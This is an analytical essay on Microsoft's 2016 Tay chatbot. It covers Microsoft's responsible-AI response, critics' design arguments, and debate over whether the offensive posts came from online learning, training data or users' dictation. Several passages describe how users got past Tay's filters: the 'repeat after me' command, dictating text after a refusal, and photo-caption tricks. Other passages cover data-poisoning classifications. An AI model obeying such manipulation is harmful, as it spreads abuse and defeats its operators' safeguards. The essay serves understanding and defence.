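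In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, an internal AI ethics board that could give advice but not enforce it. The Office of Responsible AI, which can enforce policies, followed in 2018, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* It also examines sensitive uses of AI, such as a system that could lead a bank to refuse someone a loan. Most of the policies were still in a pilot phase in 2020.

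ITPro presented all this as a response to Tay, but Natasha Crampton, the head of the office, did not mention Tay in the remarks the article quoted. Better evidence of a link is an article on AI principles that Nadella published in Slate about three months after the takedown. ITPro treats that article as the origin of the later policies. The timing suggests a connection, but Microsoft was also adding AI to all its products, which gave it other reasons to write down principles.

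In November 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for developers of chatbots. Cheng (2018), in *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, called them "a work in progress". Microsoft advised, for example, that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics, which is close to the policy it had already applied to Zo. When it explained where the guidelines came from, Microsoft named the 1990s chat program Comic Chat, its digital assistant Cortana, and Zo, but not Tay. Microsoft probably made Zo cautious because of Tay, in which case Tay influenced the guidelines indirectly.

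Microsoft's AI red team looks most like a direct answer to the events of March 2016. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find flaws before outsiders do. Microsoft formed this one in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on its tests of more than 100 products. Tay would have benefited from testers like the team's members, who play various attackers, including "a creative teenager pulling a prank" (Ray, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*).

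Yet Microsoft has traced the team to other causes. Its *3 takeaways* (2025) attributes the team's formation to the growing range of risks from AI. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder, wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that the work grew out of academic research on fooling AI systems, such as a demonstration in which an image-recognition program mistook a panda for a gibbon. According to Ray, he started with cybersecurity experts and only later joined forces with researchers who were studying harmful output. Siva Kumar also described creative, malicious people with "little technical ability" as a new kind of adversary that arrived with generative AI. He would hardly have called them new if he had built the team in response to Tay, which had faced many such adversaries in 2016.

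## The critics' account: a foreseeable failure of design and supervision

Microsoft's critics accept that people set out to abuse Tay, but they blame the company for releasing a chatbot that was so easy to abuse and for supervising it badly. In two tweets that Neff and Nagy quote, Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, blamed "content neutral algorithms", presumably meaning programs that treat an insult like any other text. Quinn also wrote that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed.

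Caroline Sinders, a design researcher, wrote after the takedown that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw". She thought Microsoft had made things worse by choosing Twitter, which had a long history of harassment, especially of women. Developers call unintended behaviour a bug and intended behaviour a feature, and Sinders counted Tay's racism as a feature. Tay picked up slurs because Microsoft had built it to talk with strangers in public and learn their language.

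Taken literally, this would condemn every chatbot that learns from the public, since users can teach any of them something vile. Sinders set a more practical standard in a discussion with three botmakers that Autostraddle published in April 2016. She recalled a design class in which students had to list every way their proposals could fail or be misused. Allison Parrish, one of the botmakers, explained that a list would not be enough because a program has only the words to work with, while the harm in a sentence depends on who is speaking, to whom and why. No program will therefore always produce harmless language, and Parrish concluded that nobody could "set it and forget it" with a bot as versatile as Tay.

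### Precedents and precautions

The critics' best evidence that Tay's failure was foreseeable dates from before March 2016, because it doesn't rely on hindsight. According to Fortune (2016), Coca-Cola had launched a bot a year earlier that retweeted messages from fans, and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Users later did something very similar to Tay with "repeat after me". The AI expert Azeem Azhar, quoted in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, traced such pranks back almost two decades, to internet polls that voters had hijacked for fun.

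Azhar also thought Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or given a canned reply, and should not have been able to repeat users' comments, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). To stop a bot from using slurs, the botmaker Parker Higgins said, "You just add one more line." Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quoted him and called the lack of safeguards negligent.

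These measures would have prevented some of the worst posts, including the reply that the Holocaust "was made up". Higgins's extra line would have done less, because Tay could call feminism a cancer without using a slur. Blocking repetition would have stopped the method that 4chan users advertised, but not every offensive reply came from it. On launch day, MIT Technology Review's reporter remarked that Tay probably couldn't summarise a Wikipedia entry, and Tay answered this mild provocation with a comment about Taylor Swift and rape.

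### Why learning software might demand more care

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the most systematic case against Microsoft. It defines learning software as software that "changes its program in response to its interactions", and argues that developers of such software owe the public more care than other developers do.

The critics begin with ordinary software, whose code stays the same after release unless the developer changes it. If a spreadsheet adds up a column wrongly, someone who knows the code can eventually find and correct the faulty lines. Members of the public can help by reporting errors in a trial version, because the developers have the same code.

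Learning software keeps changing while people use it, so the version that fails may be one no developer has examined. It also typically contains a neural network, and its developers may be unable to tell which part of the network produced a particular reply. Miller and colleagues attribute these problems to the nature of the software and don't accuse the developers of incompetence.

Miller and colleagues argue that a developer cannot be confident about how learning software will behave after release. On their argument, such software always has some vulnerability like the one Peter Lee apologised for overlooking. Microsoft may not have been able to predict that particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to do something unexpected and limited the damage in advance. They call a release without a clear sense of the possible outcomes "reckless". A developer learns less from testing learning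 software before release than from testing a spreadsheet, and so has an "additional burden of care" to take other precautions.

The critics argue that developers should control what the software initially learns from, test and filter it more than ordinary software, and be open about what they don't know. They also call for laws to protect the public and something like the review boards that universities use to vet experiments on people. In their view, Microsoft was experimenting on the public and should have started with volunteers.

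The argument fits Tay only if Tay was learning software in their sense. The "repeat after me" command did the same thing every time, so unpredictability does not explain the posts that users dictated through it. For those posts, Microsoft faces the simpler charge that it left a dangerous command switched on.

The point about neural networks may not fully apply either. If Tay worked like XiaoIce, its ordinary replies were stored sentences, and an engineer could have found and deleted an offensive one. Darius Kazemi, another of the botmakers in the Autostraddle discussion, suggested that Tay could have attached a note to each reply showing where it had learned it. That would be hard with a neural network that composes its own sentences but fairly easy with a database. Even so, nobody could have known in advance which stored sentence Tay would pick in a given conversation, and a sentence that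 is harmless on its own can be appalling as a reply to certain questions.

### The quick shutdown

Miller and colleagues consider the objection that Microsoft showed diligence by shutting Tay down quickly. They answer that the takedown was a reaction to harm the company should have prevented. They also point out that Lee never made clear how closely anyone was watching. Staff may have acted because they saw the tweets, or only because others objected. They ask whether Microsoft was so eager to learn from Tay that it left the chatbot running until outside pressure became too strong.

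The timing fits their suspicion, since Quinn complained publicly almost three hours before Tay signed off. But if Microsoft was already deleting racist tweets during the day, as Know Your Meme reported, its staff had noticed the problem before the takedown and chosen a milder remedy. That would mean they were watching, but it would also make the delay harder to excuse. The record contains no evidence that Microsoft kept Tay online for the research.

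### Could people have monitored Tay?

Miller and colleagues call human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, a minimum professional standard. They write that it would have kept all the offensive posts from the public, and that the attackers would probably have decided Tay was immune when they saw no results.

This would be true only if people had approved every post before it appeared. Tay's average rate would have required about seventeen reviewers at any one time, or perhaps forty in all with shifts and breaks. Microsoft could have paid forty people for a day, but tired reviewers make mistakes. If they had wrongly approved one percent of a thousand offensive posts (both figures are invented), ten would still have gone out, which is enough to make the news. One or two people reading the posts after they appeared could not have kept the first offensive ones from the public, but they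 could have stopped Tay much earlier in the evening.

Microsoft could also have slowed Tay down. At six posts a minute, one reviewer could have approved every post, and Tay would have posted about 5,800 times in sixteen hours instead of 96,000. Small botmakers already worked at a pace they could supervise. Boing Boing (2016), summarising Sarah Jeong's interviews for the magazine Motherboard, describes a botmaker named Dubbin whose chatbot, Olivia Taters, replied only to people who followed it. He often deleted its offensive tweets by hand. He was amazed that anyone would let a bot tweet "ten thousand times an hour" and not expect to regret it. Tay averaged about 6,000 an hour, which was still too many for his method to work.

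Slowing Tay down would have left most people without an answer, and Microsoft could not have kept approving replies individually for a product with tens of millions of users, like XiaoIce. But these are weak objections to monitoring Tay on its first day, when Microsoft knew least about what it would do.

### Who answers for a program that learns

Philosophers had disagreed about such cases for years. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from the same unpredictability as Miller and colleagues but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if the makers of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, they "cannot be held morally responsible" for it. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected a gap, meaning harm for which nobody is responsible.

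Miller and colleagues reply in effect that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Their position is more convincing in Tay's case, because Microsoft could control the release even if it could not control each reply. Matthias's responsibility gap is a greater worry when the makers have taken every reasonable precaution and the machine still does harm. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* cites philosophers who suspect that some supposed gaps are just accidents.

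Scherer (2016) took a legal approach in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, written four days after Tay's launch for the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He saw good reasons to be lenient with the designers. Rules of politeness vary with the situation and the culture and change over time, so a programmer can hardly write them all down. Restrictions that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to send racist tweets would not have deterred a troll.

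But Scherer found it even harder to blame mainly the people who teach a system. It may be impossible to trace what the system learned from whom. If thousands of people each contributed a little, it seems unfair to hold any one of them liable. Some may not know that the system is learning from them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems against corruption. He doubted that anyone would sue over Tay's tweets, and was thinking more of educational software and autonomous weapons.

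Some of these difficulties are smaller in Tay's case. A user who typed "repeat after me" and then a slur knew what would happen, and Twitter recorded the message. It is easy to hold that user responsible for the slur, but whether the user alone is responsible for Tay's post is a separate question.

Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you*, distinguish responsibility from accountability. In their usage, everyone who helped bring about the posts, including the users, can be responsible. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify what happened, and in their view only Microsoft had it. The users had to account for their own messages but not for Tay's. This seems right, since only the company could explain why the command existed or who was on duty that evening.

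They also checked whom the press blamed. Scherer thought it had concentrated on the trolls. Of 56 stories from Spanish and English-language news sites, 40 percent blamed Twitter users and 17 percent blamed Microsoft. A third described Tay as a victim, and only 12 percent mentioned harm to women or to the ethnic and religious groups Tay had insulted. The figures support Scherer, but the sample, as described, runs from April to November 2016 and so misses the first week of coverage, which is what he had read.

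Few people seriously argued that Tay itself was to blame. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) argued that bots should never be responsible for anything, and that powerful companies have to help keep it that way. She praised Microsoft for accepting responsibility in Lee's apology. A commentator for the radio station WNIJ (2016) found the apology unsatisfying.

### What Twitter users made of Tay

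Neff and Nagy studied how people on Twitter explained Tay's behaviour. They looked at tweets posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 with the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou or #tay, and selected 1,000 tweets by different users about Tay's actions and personality. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, then compared their impressions to catch anything the other had overlooked.

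Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a victim, a naive creature that had reflected society or that millennials had ruined, and blamed human beings for corrupting a neutral technology. Others feared it as a technology beyond human control and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy found neither explanation fully satisfying, and people in both groups could easily overlook the designers.

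Neff and Nagy's method suits a study of perceptions, but they did not report how many tweets expressed each reaction, so the study shows that these reactions existed but not how common they were. Their sample also left out anyone who wrote to Tay without one of the hashtags. It covered two weeks, although Tay's main run lasted sixteen hours, so many commenters may have known the chatbot only from the news.

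"Talking to Bots: Symbiotic Agency and the Case of Tay" proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what people and a chatbot do together. On this view, the users and the program produced Tay's tweets jointly, and it makes little sense to credit either alone. This is a sensible description of how a conversation produces a reply, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the result, because people who cause something together can still have very different duties. Microsoft, not the users, chose the design, the platform and the speed.

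### The comparison with XiaoIce

To support their view, Neff and Nagy wrote that the code that "became a racist sociopath" among American users was "more functional and socialized" on Chinese social networks. If the same program behaved well in one place and badly in another, the program alone cannot explain the difference.

The program was probably not the same, though, because XiaoIce avoided many more subjects than Tay is known to have avoided. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, November 2016) reported that XiaoIce gave evasive answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and even Donald Trump. When a user asked about toppling the Communist Party, it replied "Am I stupid?" and predicted that the user would take a screenshot. Microsoft confirmed that it filtered "a range of topics" but did not list them. The report came eight months after Tay,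 so some of the filters may have been new.

The users' circumstances also differed, because those in China faced censorship and, as Neff and Nagy themselves noted, the Chinese networks were less public. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show how much of Tay's behaviour was due to American users and how much to missing filters.

XiaoIce also got into trouble at times. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that in August 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging service after the chatbot told users that its "China dream is to go to America". *My China Dream is moving to the United States* (Liu) gives a similar account. The remark was harmless by American standards but embarrassing in China, and the filters had not caught it.

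Zo is a somewhat better comparison because it talked to Americans. It had tighter restrictions and a much milder record, which suggests that design mattered a good deal, though its start on a private messaging app may also have helped.

### Microsoft's answer

The critics' own experience partly supports Lee's argument that developers cannot predict every misuse without public use. Kazemi ran a bot called Two Headlines, which takes the subject of one news headline and puts it into another. He thought it needed hardly any filtering, because newspapers don't print slurs in headlines. Then he noticed that some fans particularly liked the results that put a man in a dress. Kazemi considered the joke transphobic, so he wrote a filter that estimates the gender of first names and discards mismatched headlines. Dubbin had a similar problem with Olivia Taters, which kept producing offensive statements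 that his filters did not cover.

Lee has the stronger argument about what Microsoft could have foreseen. If experienced botmakers could not foresee such things, Microsoft could hardly have foreseen everything that Twitter users would do with Tay. The volunteers whom Miller and colleagues recommend would not have behaved like trolls either.

His defence is much weaker for the misuse that actually occurred. Coca-Cola's bot had already shown that people would make a company's account quote Hitler if they could. Another botmaker in the Autostraddle discussion, known as Thrice Dotted, called it lazy to justify Tay as research, because nobody needed a bot to find out that the internet contains hate speech. Kazemi and Dubbin were supervising their bots when they discovered the faults, so they could fix them before they caused a scandal. Microsoft could have learned from the public in the same way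 if Tay had been slower and somebody had been reading its replies.

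## Did users teach Tay, or only make it repeat them?

Whether Microsoft or its critics have the better case depends partly on how the offensive words got into Tay's posts. Users may have changed Tay through online learning, so that it later produced abuse in conversations with other people. They may have dictated the abuse with the "repeat after me" command, which would not necessarily have changed Tay. Or the offensive text may have been in Tay's training data before anyone outside Microsoft talked to it.

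Suppose Tay tells someone that penguins are evil. If it learned this from users, someone must have sent it the idea earlier, and other people who mention penguins should get the same reply. If a user told Tay to repeat the sentence, the command and the sentence will appear just above Tay's tweet in the conversation, and the next person to mention penguins will get an ordinary answer. If the sentence came from the training data, Tay could have posted it in its first minute online, and a search of old tweets might turn up the original.

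If Tay learned from users to write offensive tweets, the fault would lie in its basic design. If users dictated the tweets, the fault would lie in the single command that let them do so. If the cause was bad training data, the fault would lie in Microsoft's filtering, and Tay could have offended people without any attack. Different tweets may have different causes, so the dispute is mainly over which cause accounts for most of the worst ones.

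### How "repeat after me" worked

A user who wanted Tay to insult penguins first sent it "repeat after me". Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then wrote "penguins are evil", and Tay posted the same words under its own name. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer described this exchange on his blog, flyingpenguin, within days of the takedown.

The user could then take a screenshot that showed only Tay's final tweet, and anyone who saw it would think Tay had volunteered an opinion about penguins. Ottenheimer compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and announcing that the tape recorder is alive. People who opened the conversation on Twitter could usually see the command, since most users had not deleted it. But Russell Thomas, who had traced the 4chan threads about Tay, noticed in Exploring Possibility Space that Business Insider seemed to have taken its pictures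 from trolls' posts rather than from the conversations.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then used the "repeat after me" command, and Tay repeated the remark. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but whatever produced the refusal evidently did not check dictated text.

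Users also exploited Tay's response to photographs, which was to circle a face and add a caption. People sent it pictures of Hitler. According to the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, in *TayAndYou* (2016), Tay had only a few captions for faces, so a user could keep trying pictures until it gave the wrong person a flattering one. A caption that suits a film star can be offensive on a picture of a dictator, even if Tay has learned nothing and nobody has dictated the caption.

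### Ottenheimer's case for dictation

Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed "tens of thousands" of tweets and that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. He called the command a backdoor, a hidden way to bypass a system's normal controls. He compared it to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts the test cards its engineers used. Somebody will eventually find out about the cards, and the fraud will work without the terminal learning anything.

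If Ottenheimer was right that racist users only made Tay repeat their own words, most of the press was wrong to report that it had learned racism from them. He thought the trolls preferred the press's version because it made them look powerful.

His evidence is hard to assess because he never published the tweets he had analysed, only what he called a "small non-random sample". The sample can show that users dictated some tweets to Tay, but not how often. He did not report how many tweets he had judged objectionable or what standard he had used. He also stated his claim inconsistently, writing in one place that "any objectionable statement" began with the command and in another that this was almost always true.

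He cited The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, but it had not quite done so. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which drew on a search of Tay's tweets, attributed "many" of the nastiest ones to copying but added that some of the weirder ones were unprompted. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* likewise attributed only some of the offensive comments to repetition.

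Still, these accounts agree that users dictated many of the worst tweets. Ottenheimer also sensibly suggested that readers check any particular case by asking for the whole conversation. His "almost always" may well be right for the slurs and slogans, but it rests on one person's reading of tweets that nobody else can now examine.

### Thomas withdraws a claim

Thomas credited Ottenheimer with spotting the command, and at first he went further, writing that dictated text entered Tay's language system and became "reusable and remixable" in later conversations. He thought that the more the trolls used such phrases, the more Tay would use them too. If he was right, dictation was a method of data poisoning, and a user who dictated "penguins are evil" in the afternoon could cause Tay to say it that evening to a child who had asked about penguins.

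He soon withdrew the claim. In an update to the post, he wrote that he had looked for cases of Tay reusing dictated text later and found none. Tay seemed to repeat the text only right after the command, and the trolls then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

One person's failed search does not prove that Tay never reused dictated text, especially since Microsoft was deleting the worst tweets at the time. But Thomas's retraction is stronger evidence than a similar remark from someone who had doubted the story from the start, because he had already published the opposite view and had good reason to look for evidence that supported it.

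Thomas also thought the timing counted against the idea that Tay had learned from users. Users of 4chan spent almost six hours provoking Tay before anyone found the command, and he saw no sign that it had become corrupted in that time. This argument is weaker, since Tay might have needed more abuse or more time to change. For example, Microsoft might have added new conversations to Tay's store of replies only once a day.

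He did not doubt that trolls can corrupt a chatbot, and quoted a developer on the forum Hacker News whose own bot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer read the logs and traced the bot's hostility toward Asians to one particularly vicious user. Months later, the bot still occasionally made a racist remark. This is good evidence of learning, because the developer could identify where the abuse came from and see it return long after that user's messages. Nobody outside Microsoft has been able to do the same for Tay.

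Thomas blamed poor quality assurance before Tay's release. He guessed that engineers had added the command early in development, when they were the only people talking to Tay, and that nobody had removed it. A troll test might have missed the command if no tester typed the right words, but a check of Tay's rules should have found it. Microsoft did not mention quality assurance in its apology. Thomas acknowledged that he had not seen Tay's code or test results and might be wrong.

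### Did the command come from ALICE?

The day after Microsoft's apology, Thomas thought he had found the source of the command. One of his readers had remembered a similar feature in older chatbots written in AIML, a language in which programmers list message patterns and the reply to each. The best-known AIML chatbot is ALICE, whose rules are free to copy. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE's rules or a similar set for Tay's fixed replies and failed to remove a dangerous one.

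His own evidence fits this poorly. He looked up a set of rules based on a 2001 version of ALICE and found that the bot refused the command "repeat after me" and asked for a conversation instead of "word games". When he tried the command on a public version of ALICE, it replied with three dots. ALICE did obey a different command, "repeat this", and returned whatever text followed those words in the same message.

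Tay also handled the command differently. It acknowledged "repeat after me" and then copied the user's next message, so it had to remember that it was in copying mode. ALICE's "repeat this" rule needs no such memory. Microsoft could have modified the rule, and Thomas allowed for this by mentioning altered versions of ALICE and similar libraries. But a repeat command is one of the simplest features to add to a chatbot, and Microsoft's team could easily have written its own.

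Better evidence would be Tay answering several unusual questions with ALICE's exact fixed replies. Such a match would be unlikely to happen by chance, and a shared set of rules would be the obvious explanation. Thomas's post contains no such match, but Ottenheimer called Thomas's findings "scientific proof".

None of this undermines the more important conclusion that the command was a rule, since programmers can write such a rule with or without ALICE. Tay did the same thing every time, whatever text the user supplied, and a model that had learned to chat from examples would be unlikely to behave so reliably.

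### A month-old joke

Merity argued that Tay was toxic before it was released. One of its replies had seemed witty to him until he found that it duplicated, word for word, a reply from a month earlier. Tay was not online then, so the joke almost certainly came from its training data. Tay could instead have copied the reply from a user who pasted it into a conversation on launch day, but this is far less likely.

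Merity added that many of the replies that drew the most attention, whether clever or offensive, were probably near copies of older text. He thought it "entirely possible" that Tay had not learned online at all.

The duplicate is good evidence that Tay used sentences other people had written before the launch. It is weaker evidence about the offensive tweets, because the copied reply was a joke. Merity would have needed to find an older copy of one of the worst tweets to show that they had the same origin. The duplicate doesn't rule out online learning either, since XiaoIce combined old internet text with sentences from its own conversations.

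Merity assumed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, which composes a reply one word at a time. He explained the copying as overfitting, in which a model memorises examples from its training data instead of learning general patterns. A simpler explanation is that Tay was a retrieval-based chatbot, which normally replies by copying whole sentences. One commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research, called it a search engine. The comment is anonymous, but it fits Merity's duplicate better than his own theory does.

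Merity also warned against reading too much into a machine's strange replies. When Google researchers asked a conversational model trained on film and television subtitles what was immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child". Reporters loved such lines, but Merity thought the model was more or less producing random film quotes. People could make the same mistake about Tay by treating a stranger's old joke or slur as an opinion it had formed that day.

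### Replies that nobody dictated

The best-known reply that no user dictated is Tay's remark that Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Guardian found it in a long and fairly dull conversation, in which Tay had written things like "new phone who dis?" before the user asked whether Gervais was an atheist. Thomas found a copy of the conversation in Google's cache and confirmed that no "repeat after me" came before the reply. So Ottenheimer was wrong to suggest that every objectionable tweet began with that command, though his "almost always" could still be right.

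Several writers took the Gervais reply as a sign that users had changed Tay. The Verge inferred that "some of the bad stuff Tay is being told is sinking in". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) went further and reported that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its only example was the Gervais reply.

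But even when nobody dictated a reply, Tay may not have learned it from users. People had argued about Hitler and atheism online for years, so the training data could have contained something similar. Tay could also have put the sentence together itself. Thomas suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that he learned religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". On this view, Tay had connected Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism from a large body of text and combined them into a false statement about Gervais.

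A simple search for earlier uses of the sentence could distinguish these possibilities. If a user sent it to Tay earlier on 23 March, Tay probably learned it from that user. If it was on the internet in February, it probably came from the training data. If it appeared nowhere before Tay posted it, Tay probably composed it. None of the writers who cite the reply as evidence of learning reports such a search.

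Other replies are even easier to explain. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "it was made up", which would be a good answer to a question about a film plot or a celebrity rumour. A program with no information about the Holocaust could have produced this tweet, one of Tay's most notorious, by picking the reply from a store of harmless sentences, without offensive training data or teaching from trolls.

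The Verge also found that Tay contradicted itself about Caitlyn Jenner. One tweet called her "a hero" and "a stunning, beautiful woman", and another asked how she could have won woman of the year when she "isn't a real woman". Nobody had asked Tay to repeat either sentence. A program that draws on many people's sentences is likely to contradict itself like this, but the contradictions don't show when those people wrote them. The sentence in the second tweet may well be old, because Glamour magazine had honoured Jenner at its Women of the Year awards in late 2015, and people were more likely to be complaining about it then than in March 2016.

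BuzzFeed News made the strongest claim for learning. It reported that Tay had absorbed hate speech until it began to "regurgitate" it on its own, and it described "repeat after me" as how trolls taught Tay. But in its examples, users dictated text and sent pictures. The user whom Tay refused had joined in after others had shown what Tay could be made to say, so even after a good deal of abuse, Tay did not readily volunteer an antisemitic remark. The refusal may have been a fixed reply that learning would not have changed, but BuzzFeed's example still supports dictation better than learning.

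### What still favours learning

The best reason to believe that Tay learned from users is that Microsoft described it that way, both on Tay's website and in its first statement about the offensive replies. XiaoIce also learned from its users, and Satya Nadella's later remark about a "corpus attack" suggests that Tay did too. If Tay had no online learning, Microsoft could easily have defended itself by saying so, but it never did.

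Many journalists assumed that Tay learned from users as it talked to them. The Guardian, as Thomas quoted it, reported that in most cases Tay was only repeating users' inflammatory statements, but added that "the nature of AI means that it learns from those interactions". That assumption about AI in general is false for many chatbots. Snopes stated that Tay was programmed to edit people's replies into new thoughts and sentences, but did not explain how it knew this.

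MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the words "AI", "learning" and "smarter" in accounts of Tay, but also reported that Microsoft had designed Tay to incorporate text from its conversations with users. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. A program that saves a stranger's sentence and repeats it to someone else has not understood anything, but it has still learned online, and trolls could exploit that.

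So Tay probably had some ability to learn from users, but this doesn't mean it learned the abuse. Microsoft may have filtered new conversations before adding them, as it did with XiaoIce, or taken Tay offline before the evening's messages reached its store of replies. No published example shows Tay taking an offensive sentence from one user and later using it, unprompted, with another. There are many documented examples of dictation, and Merity's duplicate is direct evidence that Tay reused text from before the launch. On the public record, dictation best explains the slurs and slogans, while old or badly matched text explains the unprompted replies at least as well as learning does.

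### Poisoning in the security catalogues

Security specialists have nonetheless made Tay a standard example of data poisoning. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists it as "Tay Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry names the attackers as "4chan Users". According to MITRE, Tay used the messages they sent it on Twitter as training data, and they skewed this data with the "repeat after me" command, which led Tay to produce abuse in conversations with innocent users.

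The argument depends on the claim that dictated text entered Tay's data. Thomas made the same claim in March 2016 and withdrew it when he could not find an example. MITRE's entry doesn't give one either. It cites the IEEE Spectrum article and follows it closely, including the word "internalization" and the idea that Tay repeated the trolls' language unprompted. If MITRE relied on that article, its evidence is the Gervais reply, which came from a conversation where nobody had used the command.

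The entry is harder to dismiss because MITRE lists Microsoft as the organisation that reported the incident. If Microsoft's engineers supplied the description, it comes from people who could have read the logs, and it would be the company's clearest statement that users changed Tay. But MITRE may only mean that Microsoft had published an apology, which the entry cites. In that apology, Microsoft does not mention the command or claim that Tay's data changed.

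*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly calls Tay the first real-world example of a poisoning attack. According to the guide, Microsoft's chatbot "was updated in real-time based on user interactions" and the attackers were counting on this. Its source for the incident is *Building Trustworthy AI* (2024), a report by the security company Nisos. The report's public summary names Tay as a real-world example of data poisoning but offers no evidence that anyone altered Tay's data.

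Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by adding or changing examples. MITRE's definition of *Poison Training Data* also requires someone to tamper with a dataset. Getting Tay to repeat a phrase does not meet either definition by itself, because it changes one post and none of the training data. Any racist tweets that Microsoft accidentally collected before the launch would not count as an attack either, because nobody put them in the data to corrupt Tay.

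It is also unclear whether the attackers were counting on updates, since the 4chan users seem to have known little about how Tay worked, and the command gave them results at once. NIST's guide has a more suitable category, the direct prompting attack, in which someone gets bad output from a working AI system by typing something into it. But the guide reserves this category for generative AI and discusses Tay in its chapter on predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast.

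The published evidence is not enough to show that users "poisoned" Tay on 23 March 2016, though that description may still turn out to be right. "Abuse of a repeat command" would accurately describe a large share of the worst tweets. Tay's case still fairly illustrates a real danger, because a chatbot that reuses the public's messages without good filters can be corrupted, as the developer on Hacker News discovered.

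### How coordinated the users were

In its apology, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*). A shared effort on 4chan is well documented. Besides the call to flood Tay with abuse, one user posted instructions for the command and an example to prove it worked. BuzzFeed News reported that word also spread on 8chan, a similar message board with looser rules, and that groups on both boards were tricking Tay.

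This does not mean that most of the abuse came from the boards. The first person to discover the command found it by chance. BuzzFeed News described the trouble as snowballing, with people joining in once they saw what others had got Tay to post. Somebody who copies a trick from a funny screenshot may never have visited 4chan or planned anything with anyone. That person adds to the abuse but is not part of a coordinated attack in the usual sense.

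The public evidence therefore shows that some users shared a method and a purpose, but not how many there were, how much of the abuse they caused, or whether anyone directed them. Both boards allowed anonymous posting, so it would be hard to match their users to Twitter accounts.

A researcher with Stuart Shulman's collection of tweets that mentioned Tay could count how many contained "repeat after me" in each ten-minute period. A sharp rise just after the instructions appeared on 4chan would suggest that the board drove the abuse, while a slow rise across many unconnected accounts would look more like ordinary imitation. The count would also give a rough idea of how many posts users dictated, even without Tay's own tweets, but it would miss private messages and tweets that users had deleted.

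### The records that would settle it

Only Microsoft could trace each reply to its source. The most useful record would be a log showing whether each reply came from a rule, a stored sentence or a model that composed new text. For stored sentences, the log would also need to record when and where Tay got them. With those details, Microsoft could determine whether the Gervais sentence came from the training data before launch or Tay learned it from a user on launch day.

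If Tay composed some of its replies, Microsoft could test whether users changed it by comparing a copy of the system saved just before the launch with one saved at the takedown. Engineers would send both copies the same few thousand harmless messages and count the offensive replies. If the earlier copy gave five and the later one gave two hundred, users would have changed Tay, and "poisoning" would be the right word. If both gave about five, users would not have changed it.

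Microsoft has not released the history of Tay's code, which would show who added the "repeat after me" command, when, and why. It also has not released the full conversations, which would show how many of the offensive posts directly followed that command. Ottenheimer estimated this number but did not publish his data. Under its one-year limit on keeping conversations, Microsoft may have deleted the most important ones by the spring of 2017.

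## The argument that Tay shows a misbehaving AI can be switched off

Outsiders still disagree about why Tay wrote what it did, yet Microsoft stopped it within a day. The episode therefore seems to support a reassuring view, that people can turn off an AI system if it misbehaves. The argument has five premises:

1. Tay misbehaved, in the sense that it posted things Microsoft did not want it to post.
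2. Microsoft noticed.
3. Microsoft took Tay offline, and the posts stopped.
4. Nothing Tay did made this harder.
5. Other AI systems also run on machines that people control.

The conclusion is that people can switch off other AI systems that misbehave.

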